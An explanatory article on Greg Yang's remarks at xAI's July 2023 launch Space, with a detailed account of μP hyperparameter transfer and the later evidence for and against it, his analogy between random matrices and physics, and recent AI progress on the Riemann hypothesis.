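# Greg Yang's remarks in xAI's launch Twitter Space, July 2023

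## The session of 14 July 2023 and what Yang said in it

Greg Yang is a mathematician who studies very large neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In July 2023 he had just left Microsoft Research for xAI, Elon Musk's new artificial intelligence company, where he was one of twelve founding team members, including Musk. According to DoNews' *xAI* news page, he worked there until January 2026, when he moved to an informal advisory role because of Lyme disease.

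In its launch announcement of 12 July, xAI (2023) invited the public to meet the team and ask questions on Twitter two days later. The meeting was a Twitter Space, a live audio session open to the network's users. It started about ten minutes late, with more than 40,000 people listening according to PYMNTS's *Musk's Giant-Killing AI Project Is Starting Small With Huge Goals*, or over 30,000 according to another press report. *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) gave its length as 90 minutes, while *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) gave it as nearly two hours. The late start may explain part of the difference.

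Musk said xAI would build "a good AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to understand the universe (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). He thought the safest AGI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because such a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than a world without people.

Eleven colleagues then introduced themselves, with Yang eighth. Musk had asked them for their backgrounds and what they wanted to do at the company. Partway through, someone, presumably Musk, told them not to be shy and to brag a little, which is relevant context for Yang's description of his own work as foundational. After the introductions, the team talked among themselves and then took questions from listeners.

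### The terms Yang used

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each made of many units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. A layer that receives the list *x* computes φ(*Wx*), where the matrix *W* contains the layer's weights and φ is the fixed function.

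The function φ matters because it is nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without it, two layers in a row would compute *W*₂(*W*₁*x*), which equals (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*, so a single layer with the matrix *W*₂*W*₁ could replace them. A network with no nonlinearity is therefore a product of matrices, however many layers it has. Yang starts from this fact in his remark about physics later in the session.

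The width of a layer is the number of units in it. The number of weights grows quickly with width. Connecting one layer of 1,000 units to another takes a million weights, and with 10,000 units in each layer it takes a hundred million.

Nobody sets those weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If *L* is the error and *w* is one weight, the simplest version of the step is

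*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

and the program repeats it a great many times. The number η, the learning rate, controls the size of each step. Training does not find η; an engineer has to pick it beforehand, and that makes it a hyperparameter. The spread of the initial random weights is another. If η is too large the error can grow out of control, and if it is too small the network hardly learns at all. The obvious way to find a good value is to train the network several times with different values and compare, which costs little for a small network and a great deal for a large one. Much of Yang's reputation comes from a way round that expense.

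AGI usually means an AI able to do the range of intellectual work that people do, but there is no agreed test for it. The reporters covering the Space all defined it in similar terms. Dang and Hu described it as AI that can solve problems like a human, and Shin described it as AI at least as smart as a human. During the session, Musk set a stricter bar, saying he would not call any machine AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, while Yang measured AGI against himself.

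### Yang's introduction

Yang began by saying that he worked on "the mathematics and science of deep learning", which is the training of neural networks with many layers. He said his story began about ten years earlier, when he was an undergraduate at Harvard. He was good at mathematics, but after two years he was tired of following everybody else's path. So he left for a time and became a DJ and producer of dubstep, a style of electronic dance music that was popular then.

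Yang said the break gave him time to think about free will, what quantum physics implies for reality, which problems a computer can feasibly solve, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He then decided to make AGI happen, which perhaps made being a DJ his second dream. He wanted to build something smarter than himself, keep improving it, and through it see more of "our fundamental reality" than he could in his present form.

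Yang next turned to mathematics as a means to that end, because he had concluded that it was the language underlying all of science. He taught himself from the beginning, using textbooks. Among the first were *Naive Set Theory* by Paul Halmos and *Linear Algebra Done Right* by Sheldon Axler, which a university student can read early on. He then worked up to algebraic geometry, algebraic topology, category theory and measure theory. He wanted to be able to talk with any mathematician in the world for 30 minutes and understand their contributions, and he thought he had reached that goal.

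He then returned to Harvard and afterwards spent five and a half years at Microsoft Research. He said his best-known work there was on how to think about very wide neural networks. He named Tensor Programs, his mathematical framework for working out how a network behaves as its width grows without limit, and μP (maximal update parametrization), which he derived from it. μP is a rule for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its width, so that engineers can tune hyperparameters on a small network and reuse them on a large one. He supposed that people who build large language models might have heard of μP.

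Yang said that AGI was approaching. Separately, he said that the science and mathematics of neural networks felt to him like physics at the turn of the 20th century, when physicists discovered quantum physics and general relativity and the beautiful mathematics behind them. The dates are loose, since Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but Yang evidently believed that a young field was about to find its basic laws, and he was glad to be in the middle of it.

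He finished by wishing for an AI "as good as myself or even better at creating new mathematics" and new science. Two colleagues who spoke before him had expressed similar aims. Christian Szegedy had described seven years of trying to create an AI as good at mathematics as any human, and Tony Wu had described his dream of using AI on the subject's hardest problems. For Yang, the point of such an AI was to see further into fundamental reality, the same aim with which his story had started.

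Little of the biography was new. Yang had told the same story in January 2023, at the start of a three-hour interview about his research, The Cartesian Cafe's *Greg Yang* (2023). The episode's chapter list dates his resolve to make AGI happen to 2012. It also lists two separate breaks from Harvard, one for music and a later one for teaching himself mathematics, which his shorter account in the Space combined.

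Yang's other contribution came in the discussion after the introductions. He suggested that the mathematics of large neural networks might offer new perspectives on quantum gravity and on a "theory of everything", the physicists' term for a single theory covering all forces, including gravity. His reason was that a large network without nonlinearities roughly matches classical random matrix theory (the study of large matrices with random entries), which has many connections with high-energy physics. He called all this speculative and said he had nothing concrete to offer.

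### How reliable the record is

The wording of these remarks comes mainly from a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, which got some technical terms and names wrong. The transcript has "TensorFlow Gramps" for Tensor Programs, "MewP" for μP, "New York Networks" for neural networks and "Helmholtz" for Halmos. Guodong Zhang, who spoke after Yang, appears as "Squadron", and readers need a list of the founders, such as the one in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI*, to identify him.

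Most of the transcript's errors are easy to correct from other sources. Tensor Programs and μP both appear in the Cartesian Cafe's chapter headings, and xAI listed μTransfer, the method of carrying hyperparameters from small networks to large ones under μP, among the team's past achievements. In a Twitter post on the day of the Space, Yang wrote that people had been asking about the books, confirmed that he had mentioned Axler and Halmos, and added about forty other titles he had enjoyed over the years, from introductory texts on algorithms to Terence Tao's *Topics in Random Matrix Theory* and Michel Talagrand's *What Is a Quantum Field Theory?* It is still unclear whether the "Math 2-D5" that the transcript has Yang taking at Harvard is Math 25 or Math 55, both demanding first-year courses.

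The transcript is much more accurate for ordinary sentences. Hawley quoted Musk at length in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, and those quotations closely match the transcript except where a name comes up. For example, the transcript has "Ouija" in Musk's joke about the video-game character Luigi and his evil counterpart Waluigi. The transcript therefore probably captures the gist of what Yang said, but his technical terms need checking one by one.

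The speakers are harder to identify. The founders gave their names during the introductions, so there is no doubt which one is Yang's. After that the transcript has no speaker labels, and different voices run together within a paragraph, sometimes within a sentence. Musk's suggestion that xAI's mission was to find out "what the hell is really going on" is followed without a break by someone else's comment on the mission statement, and the remark about physics comes a few lines later, unattributed.

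There are still good reasons to attribute that remark to Yang. The speaker described his own work as "discovering the mathematics of large neural networks", which was how Yang had just described his career. The link to random matrices is also characteristic of him. The abstract of his lecture four months later at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, presented Tensor Programs as a nonlinear version of random matrix theory (Yang, 2023, *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random matrix theory in artificial intelligence*). A forum thread, *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, also reproduces a summary of the session that names Yang as the person who brought up the theory of everything. The member who posted the summary attributed it to xAI, but even a listener writing it would have heard the speakers' voices.

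There is no such support for attributing to Yang a remark about safety made late in the session. A colleague had asked Musk to sum up what he had said about regulation in a separate Space that Wednesday. Dezeen, a design magazine, covered that Space's discussion of AI safety from a Reuters report. Musk answered that regulators should gain insight before proposing rules, and that a delay of six months or a year would be worthwhile if it made AGI safe. Another speaker then added that understanding the inner workings of advanced AI was part of xAI's mission. The speaker said that aerospace engineers probably could not build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and that xAI wanted to take the same approach to safety, adapting its plans as the risks changed.

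The transcript alone gives no grounds for crediting this remark to Yang. It sounds like something a theorist of neural networks might say, but the whole group shared the theme. Zhang also said in his introduction that he wanted to understand how models behave as well as train them, and another unlabelled speaker insisted that the team was there to understand and not only to build. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out "what the hell is really* (2023) linked to a recording of the session, from which someone who knows the founders' voices could identify the speaker.

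If the rocket comparison is set aside, no remark securely attributed to Yang deals with AI risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). He spoke of building something smarter than himself but mentioned no danger in it. Others did raise dangers in their introductions. Kyle Kosic, an engineer formerly of OpenAI who spoke just before Yang, said the biggest was a monopoly of AI by a couple of companies. Yang's silence is weak evidence about his opinions, because Musk had asked the founders about their work and their hopes, nobody is on record as asking Yang about safety, and some of the unlabelled voices in the later discussion may have been his.

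## The mathematics of scaling that Yang described

In the Space, Yang said that μP lets builders of a large model extrapolate its best hyperparameters from small networks. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning*, a seminar abstract from his time at Microsoft, Yang wrote about enormous networks that are "too expensive to train more than once", which rules out trial and error at full size.

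The obvious shortcut of copying a small network's settings to a larger one normally fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), in which Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced μTransfer, demonstrates this with image classifiers trained at widths from 256 to 8,192. The classifiers used the standard parametrization, the default rules in common software for initial weights and learning rates, which gives every layer the same learning rate at every width. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one.

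### Networks of unlimited width

Yang studied what happens to a network as its width *n* grows without limit. In a very wide layer, the random differences between individual weights average out, as heads and tails do over many coin tosses, and quantities such as the network's output approach values that a mathematician can calculate. Tensor Programs writes everything a network computes, including its training steps, as a sequence of elementary operations, mainly multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed function to each number in a list. Its central result, the Master Theorem, gives the values that averages over the units converge to.

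The limit depends on the parametrization. With the standard one and a fixed learning rate, the network's output after a single training step grows without bound as width increases. Dividing every layer's learning rate by *n* prevents this, but then the response of each unit inside the network to an input hardly changes from its random starting value. This is the kernel regime. Such a network can still fit its training data by recombining the random features it started with, but it learns no new ones. In a language model, the lists of numbers that represent words would stay close to random, however much text the model was trained on. Practical networks do learn features, so this limit describes them poorly.

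Yang and Hu therefore looked for rules under which feature learning survives in the limit, and found μP. Under μP, training changes the response of every layer by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as *n* grows. If the graph of final error against learning rate also approaches a fixed curve, its lowest point should converge too, so two sufficiently wide networks should have nearly the same best learning rate. Yang saw this as one case of the Optimal Scaling Thesis, his name for a proposed link between infinite-size limits and the best design of large models.

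### The rule for a hidden layer

The rule for a hidden layer, one between the input and output layers, follows from how sums of *n* terms behave. Take one unit that receives the numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, each of size about 1, and computes

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

At the start, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Some terms are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical size of *z* is σ√*n*. Keeping *z* near 1 at every width requires σ² = 1/*n*, which the standard parametrization already uses.

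Training behaves differently. Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step so that its size is about η, whatever the size of the gradient (the derivative ∂*L*/∂*w* in the basic training step). For a single training example, the gradient for the weight *w*ⱼ is δ*x*ⱼ, where δ measures how the error responds to *z*. Adam therefore moves *w*ⱼ by about η in the direction opposite to the sign of δ*x*ⱼ, and the combined effect on *z* is

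Δ*z* ≈ −η · sign(δ) · (|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|).

The sign of each step is determined by the input that multiplies it, so the terms don't cancel and their sum grows like *n*. The learning rate must therefore shrink like 1/*n* to keep Δ*z* the same at every width.

Suppose an engineer finds that 0.008 is the best rate at width 256. Width 4,096 is 16 times larger, so the rule gives 0.008/16 = 0.0005. If the inputs have an average magnitude of 1, one step changes *z* by about 2.05 in both the small network (0.008 × 256) and the large one (0.0005 × 4,096). If the engineer had kept 0.008, the change in the large network would have been about 32.8, 16 times too big.

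An embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word, involves no sum over the width, so its learning rate stays constant as the width grows. The output layer has a learning rate proportional to 1/*n* and a smaller initial variance, 1/*n*². Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network therefore does not solve the problem, because a rate low enough for the hidden layers leaves the embeddings almost untrained.

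### The experiments of 2022

*Tensor Programs V* tested the method on networks of increasing size. The smallest language test was German-to-English translation with a model of 40 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With the same amount of computing, the team could try 5 combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version with 4 million parameters. Over 25 repetitions of the search, the median translation score was 35.33 with μTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The software's default settings, which had presumably been tuned extensively, scored 35.40. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

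The gain was clearer with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The team tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters and used the best one for both BERT-base (110 million) and BERT-large (350 million). The whole search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large's test loss, which measures error on text kept out of training, was 1.683, compared with 1.731 using a well-tuned published recipe.

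The best-known test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The team tuned a network of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, then trained the full model at width 4,096. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. The team compared the result with the original 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions and with a new run of the smaller one using OpenAI's settings. HellaSwag and LAMBADA, in the table below, test how well a model completes passages of text.

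| | 6.7B with μTransfer | 6.7B re-run | 6.7B original | 13B original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no worked examples (%) | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| LAMBADA, no worked examples (%) | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples (%) | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |

Across the full set of tests, the team judged its model comparable to the one with twice the parameters. Yang's seminar abstract repeated this claim "with some asterisks", and at least two caveats apply. The re-run was meant to isolate the effect of the settings, but it mistakenly encoded word positions differently from the μTransfer model. The μTransfer model also kept diverging for numerical reasons until the team switched to 32-bit arithmetic, whereas the comparison models used 16-bit, and the team had no computing budget left to repeat the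 baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the position encoding or the arithmetic. The evidence that a 40-million-parameter network can supply workable settings for one 168 times larger is much stronger than the evidence that those settings improved performance as much as doubling the model's size would.

The paper's theory supported transferring settings across width only. The evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time came from experiments with transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The paper listed weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, among the settings that do not transfer.

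### Proof and counter-evidence

For several years nobody had proved that the best learning rate converges under μP. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, first released in November 2025, proved it for linear networks of any depth, trained by plain gradient descent on a squared error, with the first and last layers held fixed. After any number of steps, the output of such a network is a polynomial in η. Hayou used the Master Theorem to show that the polynomial's coefficients converge as width grows. It follows that the best η converges to a positive constant, provided the limiting error curve has a single lowest point. For one step of training, the gap between the best η and that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. Under the standard parametrization, the best one-step rate falls to zero as width grows.

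A linear network can represent only what a single matrix can, so the theorem applies to models far simpler than a chatbot. Hayou also trained small nonlinear networks with Adam, and the best learning rate again stayed the same, but this result is experimental, not proved. The proof shows that Yang's mechanism is real in a simple case, but leaves open whether it explains transfer in large language models.

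There is good evidence that it explains only the beginning of training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how updates line up with inputs while they trained language models of up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The derivation above used a single example, but in their runs each update averaged over 1,048,576 tokens, far more than the width of any layer. A token's own contribution to the update lines up with that token, but the contributions of a million others add noise that can outweigh it. The weights, meanwhile, come to consist mostly of past updates and line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do. The ratio of the updates' alignment to the weights' alignment, which is assumed to grow like √*n* in μP, soon fell to about 1 at every width they compared.

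From then on, a wide network needs the same relative change in its weights per step as a narrow one, and μP's lower learning rate would make that change too small. Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay compensates for this. In the usual version, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the decay setting, and over a long run the relative size of an update settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). In the example above, cutting η by a factor of 16 with λ unchanged would leave updates four times too small. Raising λ by the same factor, for example from 0.1 to 1.6, keeps ηλ constant. The best learning rate transferred well with that adjustment and poorly without it. They argue that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that a specially shaped warm-up (an initial period of rising learning rates) could largely replace it, though the warm-up sometimes needed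 tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

Defenders of μP can accept all of this and still use the method. The paper calls μP with adjusted weight decay "a perfectly valid and practical way" to get the benefit, and names several openly documented language models built with some form of μP. But the 2022 recipe needs an addition for long training runs, and researchers disagree about what to add. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting published rules for scaling weight decay, and notes that all three contradict observations that larger models benefit from more weight decay.

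In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated which part of μP produces its benefits. They identified four differences from a standard setup and trained transformers with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters. The embedding layer's learning rate accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Raising it to the level μP prescribes made the standard setup match full μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the standard setup's instabilities. They concluded that the full set of μP's conditions is excessive. Each configuration ran only once, on one dataset.

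This is less damaging to Yang's theory than it may sound. Their "standard" setup already divided every layer's learning rate by *n*, so it included the hidden-layer rule derived above. They found that most of the remaining benefit comes from exempting the embeddings from that division, as μP does.

### Transfer at larger scale and over longer runs

The most direct challenge to μTransfer as a practical tool came in January 2026, when *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues) compared it with a method that uses no theory of width. The researchers trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters at various learning rates, fitted a formula for the best single rate given model size and amount of data, and extrapolated. They then used both methods to choose settings for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their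 many sub-networks. These models had 4 billion and 12 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% with the fitted rate and 42.23% with μTransfer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese counterpart, it scored 42.81% with the fitted rate and 40.58% with μTransfer.

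Zhou and colleagues attribute this to changes in network design since 2022. Many recent transformers include QK-Norm, a step that rescales the numbers used in attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another). With QK-Norm, the internal quantities that μP controls did not grow uncontrollably in the standard setup. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, the attention values did grow uncontrollably, as the 2022 paper had described. They did not test networks without experts.

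A defender could also point out that the test did not isolate width. The μTransfer settings came from runs of about 200 billion tokens, and the team used a separate rule to adjust them for 500 billion. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the best learning rate reliably falls as training lengthens, but no well-tested theory predicts by how much. Zhou and colleagues took their rule from work that, according to the same paper, predicts that the rate should fall with the square root of the amount of data. The paper finds that too steep, and its measurements fit a cube root better. Going from 200 to 500 billion tokens lowers the rate by 37% under a square-root rule and 26% under a cube-root rule. The difference is modest and probably does not account for the whole gap.

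Other measurements also fit something close to a cube root. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found that under μP a rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for widths of 128, 256 and 512. At a fixed width, however, the best rate fell with the cube root of the number of steps, in runs of 5,000 to 20,000. The formula that Zhou and colleagues fitted has a similar exponent, 0.35, for data. If the rate of 0.0005 in the example above suited a run of 5,000 steps, a run of 40,000 would need about 0.00025. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on training a video model, is an exception. Its team carried μP settings from 1,000 steps to 100,000 "with minimal adjustment", where a cube root would imply a rate almost five times lower. This may be because they used an unusual optimizer that constrains the weights.

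The best practical evidence for μP comes from a study that handled width and training length separately. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted μP to mixture-of-experts models and to Muon, a newer optimizer that many large open models now use. The best learning rate for a model with 0.6 billion parameters was also the best at two, four and eight times the width, up to 30.7 billion parameters, while under the standard parametrization it shifted. They then measured how the best rate fell with training length in small models, extrapolated to 10 trillion tokens, and used the predicted rate to train a model with 155 billion parameters. The rate worked and training was stable, but nobody trained that model at other rates, so a different one might have been better.

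Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, studied networks that mix transformer layers with state-space layers, to which the theory behind μP does not apply. The usual check that μP is working, which compares the size of internal signals across widths, failed. The best learning rate still transferred in models of up to 1.24 billion parameters, at least to within the roughly threefold spacing of the rates they tried. Removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%, but the runs lasted only 2,000 steps, too few to contradict Kosson and colleagues. The learning rate did not transfer in their tests of Muon with its own recommended scaling.

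Yang's claim therefore holds up reasonably well as engineering advice about width, although it needs separate rules for weight decay and training length, and a fitted formula sometimes does better. His explanation is more doubtful, since transfer persists in networks where the assumptions behind μP fail.

### Hyperparameters and capabilities

Even perfect transfer would show only which settings to use for the large run, not what the finished model will be able to do. According to *Tensor Programs V*, the method is useful only if the small network is wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, but still behaves differently after training. If the two behaved the same, there would be no reason to build the large one. Yang and his co-authors called it a theoretical puzzle that, as width grows, the best settings converge so much sooner than the network's behaviour.

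μP comes closest to forecasting with a statement about loss. In one test, the team trained networks of widths from 256 to 32,768 with the same settings, and the wider ones matched or beat the narrower ones at almost every point in training. However, loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a lower loss does not guarantee a better score on any particular task. In the GPT-3 experiment, the μTransfer model had a lower loss than the re-run but did worse on LAMBADA when given several worked examples.

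Safety is even less related to what the method measures. Two models of the same width, trained at the same well-chosen learning rate, can respond differently to a dangerous request if their training data differ. A developer who wants to know how a larger model will respond needs other evidence, such as tests of that model.

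## Yang's aims at xAI and what became of them

Yang saw hyperparameter transfer as an early product of a larger programme. In July 2023 he wanted a full science of large neural networks, hoped its mathematics would be useful to physicists, and wanted an AI that could create mathematics at least as well as he could. By December 2026, AI from companies other than xAI had made much progress towards the last of these aims. The science is still patchy, and his hope that physicists would use the mathematics has led to no visible result.

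### A science of large neural networks

On 12 July 2023, when xAI was announced, Yang wrote on Twitter that developing "the 'theory of everything' for large neural networks" would be central to taking AI to the next level. He added that this AI would help everyone understand "our mathematical universe", according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk’s new AI company aims to ‘understand the universe’* (2023). By "theory of everything" he presumably meant a complete account of how such networks behave, which could predict what a network would learn given its design, data and training settings.

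In the Space two days later, he used the phrase in the physicists' sense, for one theory covering all forces. In the post, a theory of neural networks leads to better AI, which then helps people understand the universe. In the Space, he suggested that the mathematics of neural networks might itself carry over to physics, which would not require a clever AI.

He also compared the field to physics at the turn of the 20th century, when physicists had exact measurements they could not explain. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a short formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off. It fitted very well, but nobody knew why until Niels Bohr derived it from a quantum model of the atom in 1913. Neural networks present similar puzzles. For example, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the length of training, and no well-tested theory explains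 that exponent. The comparison would look apt if someone derived the exponent and several other regularities from the same few simple assumptions.

Yang's theory has made a start by giving the 1/*n* rule for hidden layers, which experiments broadly support early in training. But it takes the training data as given. The Tensor Programs equations describe a network of unlimited width, and for a deep nonlinear network they are usually harder to solve than an ordinary network is to train. They don't give a short description of what a model will learn from a trillion words of text.

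The subject matter also differs. Hydrogen atoms are the same everywhere and do not change, whereas engineers redesign neural networks every year, and a new component such as QK-Norm can make an old rule less useful. Steam engines may be a closer comparison. Engineers built them for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits their efficiency, and his result applied to every heat engine, whatever its design. A theory of neural networks would need to be as general.

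In November 2023, shortly after xAI introduced its chatbot Grok, Yang told mathematicians at the Fields Institute that hyperparameter transfer had become "a critical component of frontier artificial intelligence systems", including Grok. His abstract gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because other developers have documented their use of μP. He also said that many key mathematical questions remained and that mathematicians working on them had "direct control over the future of intelligence". If he was referring to hyperparameter transfer, this is too strong, because the technique does not determine what a model will be able to do.

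Yang published some theory in his first months at xAI. In October 2023 he and three colleagues, including Hayou, released a sixth Tensor Programs paper, which extended the approach from width to depth. The extension worked for networks built from blocks of one layer each. For blocks of two or more layers, like those in transformers, the team found fundamental limitations in every infinite-depth limit of the kind they studied. Little of his later work at xAI seems to be public, so it is hard to tell how much further he got.

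### From random matrices to gravity

Yang's remark about physics summarized a long argument in a sentence or two. The argument starts from the fact that a network without nonlinearities is a product of matrices. Before training, their entries are random numbers, so the untrained network is a product of random matrices.

The best-known result of random matrix theory, Wigner's semicircle law, concerns a single Hermitian matrix, which is a square array of complex numbers with a kind of mirror symmetry about its diagonal. Suppose the array has *n* rows and its entries are random, with mean zero and variance 1/*n*. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. As *n* grows, their histogram approaches the shape of a semicircle between −2 and 2.

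The Cartesian Cafe's chapter list includes this law and the moment method, a way of proving it by calculating the average of each power of the eigenvalues. The average fourth power already shows the connection with physics. It equals

(1/*n*) Σ *W*ᵢⱼ *W*ⱼₖ *W*ₖₗ *W*ₗᵢ,

where the sum runs over every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. Random entries cancel on average unless they pair up, and four factors can pair up in three ways. Each factor can pair with a neighbour, counting the last as a neighbour of the first. There are two ways of doing this, and each contributes 1. Alternatively, the first factor can pair with the third and the second with the fourth. That forces all four indices to be equal and contributes only 1/*n*². If the entries follow a bell curve, the average is exactly 2 + 1/*n*².

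If we draw the four factors around a circle and join each pair with a line, the lines cross only in the arrangement that contributes 1/*n*². So only the drawings without crossings matter in a very large matrix.

In 1974 the physicist Gerard 't Hooft found the same pattern in gauge theory, the mathematics of the forces between particles. Quarks come in three kinds, called colours, and the field that binds them is a 3 × 3 matrix at every point in space and time. Calculations with three colours are very hard, so 't Hooft replaced 3 with a general number *N* and let *N* grow while making the force correspondingly weaker. The diagrams used in these calculations then behaved like the drawings above. Those that fit on a flat sheet without crossings dominated, and the others shrank at least as fast as 1/*N*². The approximation can be useful even for *N* = 3. In the matrix example, *n* = 3 gives about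 2.11, and the limiting value of 2 is about 5% lower.

Yang had good reason to mention random matrices and quantum gravity together. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that certain gauge theories with large *N* are equivalent to theories that include gravity in more dimensions. In 2019 Phil Saad, Stephen Shenker and Douglas Stanford showed that a simplified theory of quantum gravity, with one dimension of space and one of time, matches a random-matrix calculation term by term.

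The argument is weaker for neural networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so they are no longer independent random numbers. Yang's Tensor Programs framework addresses this by following the training steps as well as the random starting weights, which is partly why it is more general than the classical theory. In *Tensor Programs*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Yang reported that the framework gives new proofs of the semicircle law and the Marchenko–Pastur law, a similar result for rectangular matrices. The framework therefore includes classical results about random matrices, but those are the results with known links to gauge theory, and physicists already had them. Physics would gain something only if the new, nonlinear part also had such links, and Yang gave no example of one.

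The theorist's choice of limit also matters. Many infinite limits are possible, including one in which depth and width grow together, according to the abstract of a 2024 talk, Math Institutes' *Neural Networks and Products of Random Matrices in the Infinite Depth-and-Width Limit*. In a linear network of width *n* whose weights follow a bell curve with variance 1/*n*, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/*n*. After *L* layers, the logarithm of the combined factor has a variance of about 2*L*/*n*. For 100 layers of width 10,000 this is 0.02, so the length hardly varies from one random network to another. For 10,000 layers it is 2, and the length varies widely. A "large neural network" without nonlinearities can therefore mean quite different mathematical objects.

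Even a close mathematical match would not show that neural networks and gravity have anything physical in common. Random matrices also describe the spacing of energy levels in heavy atomic nuclei, which led Eugene Wigner to study them in the 1950s. In the early 1970s, Hugh Montgomery and Freeman Dyson noticed that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed, seem to follow the same spacing pattern. The same statistics appear in many large systems with very different causes, so finding them in another system gives little evidence of what causes them there.

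Other researchers have found a more direct connection. In 2020 James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner described randomly initialised networks using quantum field theory. A network of infinite width corresponds to a field whose particles do not interact, and finite width adds interactions. So far, researchers have mostly used this connection to apply physicists' methods to networks. Yang hoped that work on networks would help physics, and the best evidence for that would be a calculation about particles or gravity that physicists could not do before. He told the audience only that he could "see some patterns", and he does not seem to have taken the idea further in print.

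### An AI that creates new mathematics

Yang was explicitly agreeing with Szegedy and Wu when he wished for an AI at least as good as himself at mathematics. Szegedy's reason for the aim, in Readwise's transcript, was that high-level mathematical reasoning would show that an AI was "really understanding things" and would eventually help with programming and physics. At Google, Wu had worked on Minerva, a language model that scored higher than the average high-school student on mathematics exams, and on software that translates ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. He said the team at xAI was now pursuing a hybrid of the two toward that aim. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the AI's answer does not have to be taken on trust.

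Musk's own test for AGI was that it must have solved at least one fundamental question. He gave an example from mathematics: "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution? I don't see it."

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros, at the negative even numbers, are easy to find. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The error is about 130, well under 1,000, the square root of a million.

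In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude, the company's AI model, to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude failed but made unexpected progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already proved that at least a certain fraction of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised that minimum. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that the work showed AI was "capable of doing interesting mathematical research", not only of solving the specific problems people give it.

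The full proof came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had discovered it "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

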